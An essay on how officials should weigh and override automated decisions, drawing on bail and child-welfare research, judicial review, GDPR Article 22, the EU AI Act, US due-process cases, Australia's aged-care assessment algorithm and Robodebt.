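This second argument also applies to people whom overrides harm. A defendant whom the algorithm would have released, but whom a judge detains on a hunch, would be at home if the judge had no power to override. The argument therefore supports a right to have one's evidence considered more than a general freedom for officials to depart from outputs. An agency could reflect this by letting officers override alone in the person's favour but requiring a second approval to override against them. Allegheny County also has a one-way rule, which requires a supervisor's approval only for a decision *not* to investigate a high-scoring report. That rule puts protecting children ahead of sparing parents an investigation.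 An agency adopting a one-way rule therefore has to decide whom it most wants to protect.

### What good overrides have in common

Good overrides usually depend on *private information*, meaning facts that the official has and the system lacks. To test how the bail judges used such information, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so private information was improving their decisions, while the worse judges did worse than theirs, so it was harming their decisions. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

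Officials also do well when a malfunction is easy to recognise. A call worker who sees a long history of child-welfare cases can tell that a tool has missed it, without having to predict outcomes better than the tool does. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people can tell when software has labelled a dog as a cat, but are much less reliable at predicting which defendants will turn up in court. Brandt's task is the easier kind because it concerns the past, and other people and records can confirm where Sorley was living two years ago.

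Training helps too, though experience alone may not. The Allegheny workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Years of experience did not predict skill among the bail judges, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

One reason may be poor feedback. A bail judge never learns how the people she detained would have behaved, but she hears about a released defendant who commits a violent crime. After such a case, the worse judges detained more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it.

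Officials can't override well without time to check the system's decisions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check where they thought the AI was weak. For Brandt, that would mean checking applicants from late-reporting towns.

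Her agency could also give her the feedback that bail judges lack. Some months after each override, it could check the date against tax or school records and tell her whether she had been right. It would need to do the same for a sample of the outputs she left alone, or she would not learn of the errors she missed.

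## What the law requires of an official who receives an automated output

If a statute gives a decision to an official, she must make it herself. She may give an automated output great weight, but in many countries she acts unlawfully if she treats it as conclusive. An agency therefore cannot forbid overrides merely because tests show that its officers are bad at them. A legislature can change this by making the output itself the legal decision, and several have done so.

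### Delegation, dictation and fettering

In England, Australia and other common-law countries, people can challenge an official decision by *judicial review*, in which a judge asks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Under rules much older than computers, an official must not delegate her power without authority, let someone else dictate her decisions, or fetter her discretion with a rigid rule.

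Under the rule on delegation, an official may not hand her power to someone the law has not authorised to use it. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that a port manager's suspension of some dockers was void because only a board had the power to discipline them. Ministers have more latitude, since civil servants in their departments can decide in their name. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, warn that this latitude does not extend to outside software developers unless legislation permits it.

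An official acts under dictation if she lets someone else make her decision. In *Lavender* (1970), the English minister responsible for planning refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made it.

Fettering is subtler because officials may have policies. A policy becomes a fetter when officials will not listen to anyone with something new to say. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry refused to give investment grants for items that cost less than £25 each. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, but only because the ministry had listened to the company's argument for an exception.

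Brandt could break all of these rules in handling Sorley's application. If she treats the search result as final, a software supplier may in effect have decided the application. If she would pay him but refuses because the director instructed her to, she is acting under dictation, at least if the statute gives the decision to her. If the statute gives it to the agency, the director may instruct her, but the agency still must not fetter its own discretion. If she will not look at the certificate, she has fettered whatever discretion she has.

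In their guide, Zerilli and colleagues conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably amounts to a breach" of the rules on delegation and fettering. They also advise agencies to bar staff from interfering with a system that clearly outperforms them. That may be good engineering, but an agency that followed this advice without a statute authorising it would impose the kind of rigid rule they warn against.

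### When the official has to find a fact

The rule against fettering protects discretion, and Brandt has very little. She only has to find out how long Sorley has lived in the country and cannot decide whether fourteen months is enough. Other grounds of judicial review therefore probably matter more to him.

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) identifies several grounds of judicial review that could apply when an official relies too heavily on an automated system. The official may have failed to take account of a relevant consideration, such as the certificate. She may have used an output to answer a question the system was not designed for, which would be an error of fact or reliance on an irrelevant consideration. Or she may have breached the duty of inquiry, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts.

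These grounds have limits. Courts leave officials to judge how much inquiry is reasonable, so a judge might not fault Brandt for failing to ring the town hall if she had read the certificate and had some reason to doubt it. An English court will correct a mistake of fact only if the true position is uncontentious and objectively verifiable, and Sorley's dates are in dispute. In Australia, overlooking a document is not enough by itself. The seriousness of the error depends on how important the material was to the decision, according to a ruling cited in Hogan-Doran's article for judges, *Computer says “no”*. Sorley would have a strong case under that test because his certificate covers the whole disputed period.

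A claimant may not need to mention automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson note that if an official has ignored a relevant document, the person affected can see this and complain about it, whatever the cause. It is much harder to prove that a whole office follows the computer without thinking. Officials rarely admit to this, and the evidence is likely to be in statistics that the government may not collect or publish.

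If officers refuse all 1,000 applicants whom a system marks as not entitled, they may be rubber-stamping its outputs, or the system may have been right every time. A judge would learn more from cases in which the system was likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the search was wrong about 200 of the 300 applicants from late-reporting towns. If officers had followed it in all 300 cases despite having the certificates on file, that would be strong evidence that the officers were not reading them.

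Courts have rarely had to weigh such evidence. Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023 that judges had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six countries and found that procedural fairness problems caused by the bias had not been a major concern in any of them. How the old rules apply to Brandt must therefore be inferred from cases about ministers and dockers.

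### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to decide whether a letter that nobody had properly considered was a decision. Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter agreeing to accept about A$839,000, a figure described as including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office then told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

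The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. In dissent, Justice Kerr said that the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed when government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. The High Court refused to hear an appeal.

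The majority's view could help or harm Sorley. If the system sent him a refusal without anyone considering his file, he could argue that the agency had not yet decided his application, but he might then have nothing to appeal against. If the system sent him an approval in the same way, the agency could disown it. The view also gives agencies less reason to make sure that someone considers each file, because they can disown letters that nobody considered.

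### When a score counts as the decision

Under European data protection law, an automated output is more likely to count as a decision if the humans who receive it add little. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the article applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

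The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied these conditions to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, automatically calculated a loan applicant's score, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA had not refused the loan itself, and the bank could say that its own staff had made that decision.

The court held that the score itself was the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that the judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22. The applicant could then question the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but would have no claim under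 the article against SCHUFA, which did know.

The same reasoning could apply to Brandt's agency. If its officers almost always refuse when the screen shows "not entitled", a court might treat the output as the decision, even though an officer signs each letter. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as applying where the automated result was decisive in practice, even if the person who signs has full power to decide otherwise.

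The judgment does not settle how a court should tell whether officers assess a system's output or simply follow it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". But careful officers would also agree with an accurate system in almost all cases, so a fair test would also have to look at how officers treat contrary evidence.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's consent. An agency will usually need to rely on legal authorisation, because someone who needs heating cannot easily refuse consent. Brandt's agency would then have to identify a law that authorises automated refusals and protects the people refused.

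The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's main labour organisations, the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, reported that a compromise text circulating among member states appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally permits significant automated decisions that do not use especially sensitive data, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

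### What the AI Act requires of overseers

While the GDPR protects the person a decision affects, the EU's AI Act regulates the system by placing duties on its *provider*, usually the company that developed it, and its *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. For high-risk systems, the main human oversight duties are in Articles 14 and 26, as published by the European Commission.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
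|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4) | Provider | Supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system |
| Article 14(5) | Provider, deployer or both | Ensure that nobody acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until two competent people have separately confirmed it |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
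| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Report a system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Article 26(10) | Law enforcement deployers | Take no decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a biometric match made after the event, for instance from recorded video |

EU or national law can remove the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong identification can lead to someone being detained. Even then, the police could not act against a person solely on a match made after the event, but one officer could confirm the match.

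These duties do not yet apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a numbered copy of the amendments, includes none to Article 14 or Article 26, so the duties themselves are unchanged.

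Many agencies will have even longer to comply. For systems already in use by December 2027, the rules apply at once only if someone significantly changes their design. Otherwise, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Some systems will never come under these rules. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring method probably does not meet the Act's definition of AI, and a plain register search might not either.

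### Whether being able to override means having to

The AI Act requires that an overseer be *able* to override an output "in any particular situation". It does not require her to override a wrong one, because every duty in the table falls on a provider or a deployer. An agency could comply in full by giving Brandt a working override button, the training to use it and the authority to press it. Brandt would not break Article 14 if she then did nothing about Sorley's certificate.

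Laux and Ruschemeier offer some support for a stronger reading. They argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, a company should have to check that its measures against automation bias work, not just warn users about the bias. They would extend this duty to deployers, who control workload, training and other causes of the bias. An agency would then need officers who catch errors, but the duty would still not specify what an officer must do in a particular case.

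Even that would be difficult to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, a single decision rarely shows that bias caused it. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine, for example, time stamps showing how long an overseer spent on each decision. They also note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and suggest that its drafters may have minded mistaken rejections of an output less than mistaken acceptances. The bail judges who made worse decisions by overriding an algorithm show why an official should not habitually reject outputs.

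A duty to override is more likely to come from the statute that creates the benefit. In *Julius v Bishop of Oxford* (1880), the House of Lords accepted that an official can have a duty to use a power even when the statute's words only grant it, for instance when the legislature granted the power for the benefit of people who meet certain conditions. The heating allowance fits that description. If Brandt has the power to correct a date and is satisfied that Sorley has lived in the country for thirty-one months, the statute entitles him to the money, and she has no lawful reason to leave the refusal in place.

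An officer who only doubts the output has a duty to make reasonable inquiries, not to override it. If she paid everyone whose refusal looked doubtful, she would disregard the two-year rule just as much as an officer who never looked at a certificate.

### Scores and due process in the United States

American law has its own rule against dictation. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man facing deportation alleged that the Attorney General had circulated a list of people he wanted deported before an immigration board decided their cases. The Supreme Court held that the regulations gave the decision to the board, which had to use its own judgement. But most American challenges to automated scores rely on the Constitution's guarantee of *due process*, which requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property.

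*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin judge who had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when he sentenced Eric Loomis. The tool's maker kept the formula secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed the use of the score, partly because Loomis could check the answers and criminal records that went into it. But the court held that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that a judge must be able to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required reports containing scores to carry written warnings, including that the scores describe groups of offenders and that some studies had raised questions about their treatment of minorities.

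Those conditions require a judge to decide, but a judge who has already seen "high risk" can usually satisfy them on paper by finding other reasons for a long sentence. The warnings may help. Zerilli and colleagues report emerging evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about a tool's low accuracy reduces some effects of automation bias. But a standard warning in every report may have no more effect than the "Verify" label did in Skitka's simulator.

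Being able to check the inputs was not enough in a 2017 case about schoolteachers in Houston, Texas. The school district used secret commercial software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The district accepted that scores could contain errors but would not promptly correct one, because it would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

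A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He rejected a separate claim that using the scores was irrational, since the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The ruling is therefore weaker authority than a final judgment, but its principle is useful to someone in Sorley's position. He may have a right to enough information to show that the search was wrong about him, even if he may have no right to a better search.

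The two cases are compatible. In Loomis, the risk score was one of the things the judge considered, and the judge had to justify the sentence without it. In Houston, a teacher could lose their career because of the scores alone. A person's claim to be able to test an output is stronger when the official relies on it more.

### Software as an unpublished rule

An agency can also restrict its officials through the design of a form. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that US agencies sometimes make binding rules this way without the public notice and comment that federal law usually requires.

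His main example is eCAT, a program that disability examiners at the Social Security Administration must use. It leads them through a five-step test on a series of screens and produces the official explanation of their decision. The regulations set the five steps, but the software determines which options an examiner sees and when. In one update, the agency changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer use a particular rule to direct a decision, but it did not amend the regulation.

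A court reviewing the case sees only the explanation that eCAT produced. If the software did not allow for a lawful line of reasoning, the judge cannot tell whether the examiner considered and rejected it or never had the chance to use it. Similarly, if Brandt's screen had no field for evidence from outside the register, Sorley's file would look as though he had offered none.

The immigration agency ICE removed "release" from the recommendations that its detention software could give. Talbert cites a study estimating that this halved the number of releases. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to resume assessing people individually, after evidence that it was detaining nearly everyone. The ruling dealt with the office's practice under the detention law, not with whether the software was itself a rule.

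Agencies can reasonably reply that federal law exempts rules about internal organisation and procedure from public consultation, and that consulting on every new drop-down menu would make software impossible to maintain. Talbert would therefore limit his argument to systems that officials must use in decisions affecting benefits, liberty or other protected interests, that rule out legally permissible reasoning across cases, and that shape the record a court will see. His proposal is not settled law, and it is most persuasive when a design removes a choice that the law gives to the official, as the missing "release" option did.

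### When the legislature makes the output the decision

All these rules depend on the law leaving something for an official to decide, and a legislature can choose otherwise. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which then count as the minister's own. Germany's administrative procedure law permits fully automated decisions if another law authorises them and there is no discretion or room for judgement.

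There is a good case for this power. Elected representatives may reasonably prefer equal treatment by a program to unequal treatment by hundreds of officers, particularly when the officers make more mistakes. Unlike a software supplier, they can also answer Estlund's question about what makes the system boss. And it is more honest to legislate clearly than to have officers nominally decide but always follow the output. If the legislature has validly left Brandt no power to decide, she has no discretion to fetter by following the output.

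Courts should still check that the legislature meant to authorize the use of an automated system. Hogan-Doran quotes the Australian judge Melissa Perry, who warned that a power to delegate to a human does not necessarily include a power to delegate to a system, and that authority to use a system should be "transparent and express". A director's memo calling the search infallible would not meet that standard.

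Even where a statute makes clear whose decision an output is, as section 495A does, the decision must still apply the law correctly. Hogan-Doran lists grounds on which people could still challenge an automated decision, including that the system addressed the wrong question, left out relevant material or skipped a mandatory procedure. For example, if a programmer has coded two years' residence as two years since the first entry in the register, every refusal that results from this difference is open to challenge. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in a similar way by averaging people's incomes to work out supposed welfare debts. Zerilli and colleagues note that the courts found the scheme illegal and that the government compensated many of its victims.

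Hogan-Doran points out that the law changes, so a program may have to apply the current rule to one applicant and last year's rule to another. An official who spots an outdated rule has found a more serious error than a single wrong date, because it will recur in every similar case.

Any duty to give reasons also applies to automated decisions, unless the legislature removes it. Where the law requires the agency to explain a refusal, "the system returned fourteen months" leaves out which record the system used and why Sorley's certificate did not count. Someone will often have to find that out, even if the decision was fully automated.

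Judicial review is the hardest protection to remove. In *Anisminic* (1969), the House of Lords held that a statute barring courts from questioning a commission's determinations did not protect a determination based on a legal error. Australia's Constitution guarantees some judicial review of federal officials, and a US statute cannot override due process. A legislature can also provide for correction itself. Section 495B of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister replace some computer decisions, but only with ones more favourable to the applicant.

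A statute may automate only part of a decision, and Perry asks whether that part then counts as a separate decision. If the law made the search conclusive on residence but let officers waive the two-year rule for hardship, Brandt would have to accept the search's finding of fourteen months. She would be fettering her discretion if she treated that finding as deciding the waiver too.

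## What an official may do when overriding is forbidden

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much home care the Australian government will fund for each older person. A trained assessor collects the facts and a second official, the assessment delegate, issues the decision. Neither may change the algorithm's result, even if both think it is wrong. They still have other options, from correcting an answer on a form to resigning.

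### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Under the Support at Home program, an assessor visits or phones an older person and enters answers about their health, mobility and daily life in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels. The level depends on what the person can do, how well their needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex. A separate algorithm determines how urgently they need care.

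According to HelloCare (2025), the government's workforce guide of May 2025 allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result, and the software had buttons for this. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, which covers a Senate hearing in April 2026, dates the decision to remove the override to the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If that is right, the government had already decided to remove this power when it issued the guide. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

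The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include a script for phone calls to assessment organisations just before the launch. Assessors who recommended ongoing home support had to accept the algorithm's outcome. The override button remained for other purposes, such as recommending end-of-life care or a place in a nursing home. The department would monitor its use as part of managing the organisations' contracts, though it promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach".

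The script also gave managers a suggested answer if they were asked how anyone knew the algorithm would be right when assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. The answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial, but the number of assessments does not show how often the algorithm is right. Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the trial data, had mainly considered whether it was good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments. Their brief did not cover whether such a system could replace a human decision-maker, and they urged the department to validate the data further. They also found that assessors had hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial.

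The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has described the delegate's role in more than one way. An internal email of October 2025 stated that delegates would decide the funding levels, but the department's *Statement on automated administration actions* lists the same decisions as automated. At the Senate hearing, department official Julia Atkinson said that the delegate's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represented the person. A delegate who disagrees with a result is putting her name to a funding level she thinks is wrong if the decision is hers, but vouches only for the answers if it is automated.

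The department's legal basis for the ban is section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr, an opposition senator, disputes that the section rules out overrides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, has since agreed with the department that the law gives assessors no power to override.

### Binding without being called infallible

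Brandt's director told staff to follow the register search because it could not be wrong. The Australian government has not made that claim for the IAT. It promises to monitor and refine the algorithm, and in June 2026 it announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. The Rules require assessors to accept the tool's outcome, whatever its error rate.

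The government's main argument is consistency. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister, Sam Rae, stressed that word when he defended the tool in Parliament. Greg Pugh, another department official, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar needs had received very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors had approved 20–25% of home-care packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions they had approved up to 60% at that level. Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, and that A$4 billion in funding had built up unspent. The budget is limited, so overfunding one person can leave less for another.

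These figures are good evidence that the old system was inconsistent, although some areas may have had frailer applicants. The unspent money is weaker evidence of overfunding, because people may also leave it unspent when they cannot find a care worker. An algorithm can also be consistently wrong. If it gives too little weight to the dangers of dementia, it will underfund people with dementia everywhere.

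The tool's accuracy is hard to establish. According to an analysis in Aged Care Insite, it combines 11 validated tests, each with its own error rate, and no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people need. Egan reports that the manager of one home-care provider wrote on LinkedIn that 37% of its requests for higher care levels were now rejected, compared with virtually none before November 2025. But the provider gains from higher funding, and the earlier system, which approved nearly every request, may have been too generous.

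Figures on requests for review give some further evidence. The Medical Republic reports the figures officials gave in April, and Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports those for early June.

| Since 1 November 2025 | April 2026 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for review | about 800 | 989 |
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decisions changed | 24 | 132 |

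In all of 2024–25, under the previous system, people had made only 170 requests. By June, reviewers had confirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, which is 59% of the two combined. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% shows that a disputed result is well worth checking, but it is not the algorithm's error rate. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, and a reviewer may change a decision because of new information.

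Few people dispute their assessments. According to Aged Care Insite, the minister said there were about 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026. The low number of disputes is not very reassuring, because frail people may not recognise a wrong result or have the energy to complain about it.

### The Senate and the Ombudsman

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) lists the bill's sponsors as the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock. Under the bill, qualified assessors could change a result if, in their clinical judgement, it was wrong, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could ask for a reassessment. Aged Care Insite reports that the bill still had to pass the lower house, where the governing Labor party moved to shut down debate.

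On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae announced a concession that would let assessment organisations escalate a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, if they thought the tool had failed to cater for someone's needs. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) quotes him saying that "complex circumstances don't necessarily fit neatly into a framework". The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

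The Ombudsman published a report on the IAT on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had not adequately explained how answers produced results, and the Ombudsman concluded that, without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". Assessors also had no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate.

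A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that outside experts could scrutinise it. But the official noted that the Rules set out only the first two layers of the calculation. They did not contain the equations for the third layer, the compounding factors. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

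The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many were wrong. The finding of unreasonableness does not depend on such a test, because a department that cannot explain a result to the person affected, and lets nobody correct it, treats people badly even if most of its results are right. Because the Ombudsman did not test the results, an assessor cannot cite the report as evidence that the result in front of her is wrong.

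The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's interim report in late November also called for an immediate change in the law. Yesil adds that an override would not repair the scoring. An independent review of the scoring is due to reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

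### How Arkansas took the decision from its nurses

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. Until then, nurses had visited disabled and elderly people on a state program and used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care each should get. After the change, nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

Colin Lecher described the effects in his 2018 Verge article, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. When clients asked the nurses why their hours had changed, the nurses said the computer had done it. When the lawyer Kevin De Liban took the state to court, it emerged that the software did not properly account for diabetes and miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people with cerebral palsy.

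De Liban's clients won because Arkansas had adopted the algorithm without properly notifying the public, not because of those errors. A state judge blocked the algorithm on that ground, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order blocking it. Arkansas later moved to a different assessment system. The nurses had no power to correct the hours, and the correction came through lawyers and public records.

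The same legal argument would be harder to make in Australia, because the Aged Care Rules are public and set out the first two layers of the calculation. A challenger could still ask what authority the department had for equations that are not in the Rules.

### Options short of refusal

Suppose an assessor visits Halloran, who has early dementia. He can walk, wash and dress, but he has twice left the gas on overnight. The algorithm puts him at level 3, but the assessor thinks he needs level 5.

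Her first job is to make sure that the answers are accurate. The tool does not use assessors' free-text notes to calculate a level, so if she recorded the gas only there, it did not affect the result. She may also have skipped a cognition test that would have counted. If she finds a mistake after the decision, the delegate has 42 days to request a correction. Checking the answers is the most useful thing she can do for Halloran, because a correction can change his funding without anyone having to permit an override.

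It also creates a temptation to enter false answers. If she records that Halloran cannot dress himself, he may get level 5. In *Justice Accused* (1975), a study of American judges who opposed slavery, the legal historian Robert Cover observed that a judge torn between law and conscience could apply the law, defy it, resign, or cheat by misstating what the law was. An assessor who invents an answer is cheating in the same way. She may help Halloran, but she takes money from a limited budget on her opinion alone, exposes herself to discipline, and gives the department false data with which to refine the algorithm. She also hides the tool's fault, because a department that sees Halloran at level 5 has no reason to ask why the tool misses people who leave the gas on.

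A safer course is for the assessor to record her disagreement and the evidence for it. The note will not change Halloran's level, but a reviewer can use it, and a hundred similar notes would reveal a pattern. Department officials could not tell the Senate hearing how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. The risk to the assessor is small, although a manager watching for dissent may not welcome the note. The assessor may also come to think that writing it is all she has to do.

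Halloran or his registered supporter has 28 days to ask for a review, so she should also make sure they know this. The number of withdrawn and invalid requests suggests that people need more help with the process than a line at the bottom of a letter. It is less clear whether she should also tell them that she thinks the result is wrong. Her organisation may forbid it, and she could raise their hopes for a review that then fails. But if Halloran's daughter asks her directly, she should not pretend to agree with the result.

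Finally, she can escalate the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which began with one man's complaint, had already argued that agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. Escalation works only if the person who receives the case has the power to change the result and the time to look at it. It can also take too long for some people. If Halloran had motor neurone disease, he could lose the ability to live at home before a review lasting several months was finished.

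### What officials did about Robodebt

These options are weak because they all rely on somebody else acting. Robodebt, an automated scheme the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to claim back welfare payments, shows what can happen when nobody does. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 even in the fortnights when she had earned nothing, so the scheme could treat her benefits as a debt. Robodebt raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

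Several officials saw the problem. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to ministers still stated that no change in the law was needed. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had calculated debts by hand, told her managers that the new method was producing false debts. In early 2017 she wrote to the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell. Senior managers responded, but the scheme continued, and Taylor retired later that year.

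Terry Carney sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, so he did have the power to override. In 2017 he ruled in five cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Decisions at that level were not public, so others with the same kind of debt could not learn about them. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

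The Robodebt Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It strongly criticised senior officials who had reason to doubt that the scheme was legal and did not find out whether it was. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell and another former head of department, had breached the public service code of conduct 97 times. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, after first declining to act, decided to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

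The royal commission could establish who had known what largely because people had written it down. Taylor's letter did not stop the scheme, but it later helped show that the department's leaders had heard the objection. An official who had private doubts but kept processing debts left no record of those doubts for an inquiry to use.

The royal commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have plain-language explanations, access to the rules and algorithms, and a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman's report on the IAT found that the department had complied with neither recommendation.

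### Whether an official should refuse

The next step up is to refuse to carry out the output. The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic argument against refusing in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). He thought a civil servant's honour lay in carrying out an order conscientiously, as if he agreed with it, even if his superiors had insisted on it over his objections. He believed the whole administrative apparatus would fall to pieces without this discipline.

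Part of the argument is democratic, because Parliament authorised the Aged Care Rules and voters can remove the government that made them, while the assessor is unelected. The Senate's vote for an override weakens this point politically, but it does not change the law until both houses pass the bill.

Refusal also makes treatment unequal. If one assessor in ten refuses to apply the algorithm, Halloran's treatment depends on which assessor he gets, which is the problem the government set out to solve. The assessor may be wrong, too, even though she has seen Halloran's kitchen. About nine in ten of the bail judges discussed in an earlier section made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm. A review gives Halloran a second opinion whether or not she is right.

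The first exception to these arguments is for unlawful outputs, because a democratic mandate extends only to what the law allows. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes an Australian system that kept cancelling people's benefits for more than two years after Parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to do so. Nobody had updated the software to include that decision. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. An official who refused to process them would have been upholding Parliament's decision. Australian public servants must follow "lawful and reasonable" directions, so a direction to break the law does not bind them, though an official who refuses on this ground may have misread the law.

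A second exception is for grave and irreversible harm. An appeal can restore a year of underpaid benefits, but it cannot fully undo a deportation or bring back someone who has died without care. The official may also be wrong, though, and if refusing might cause equally grave harm, she has no clear reason to refuse.

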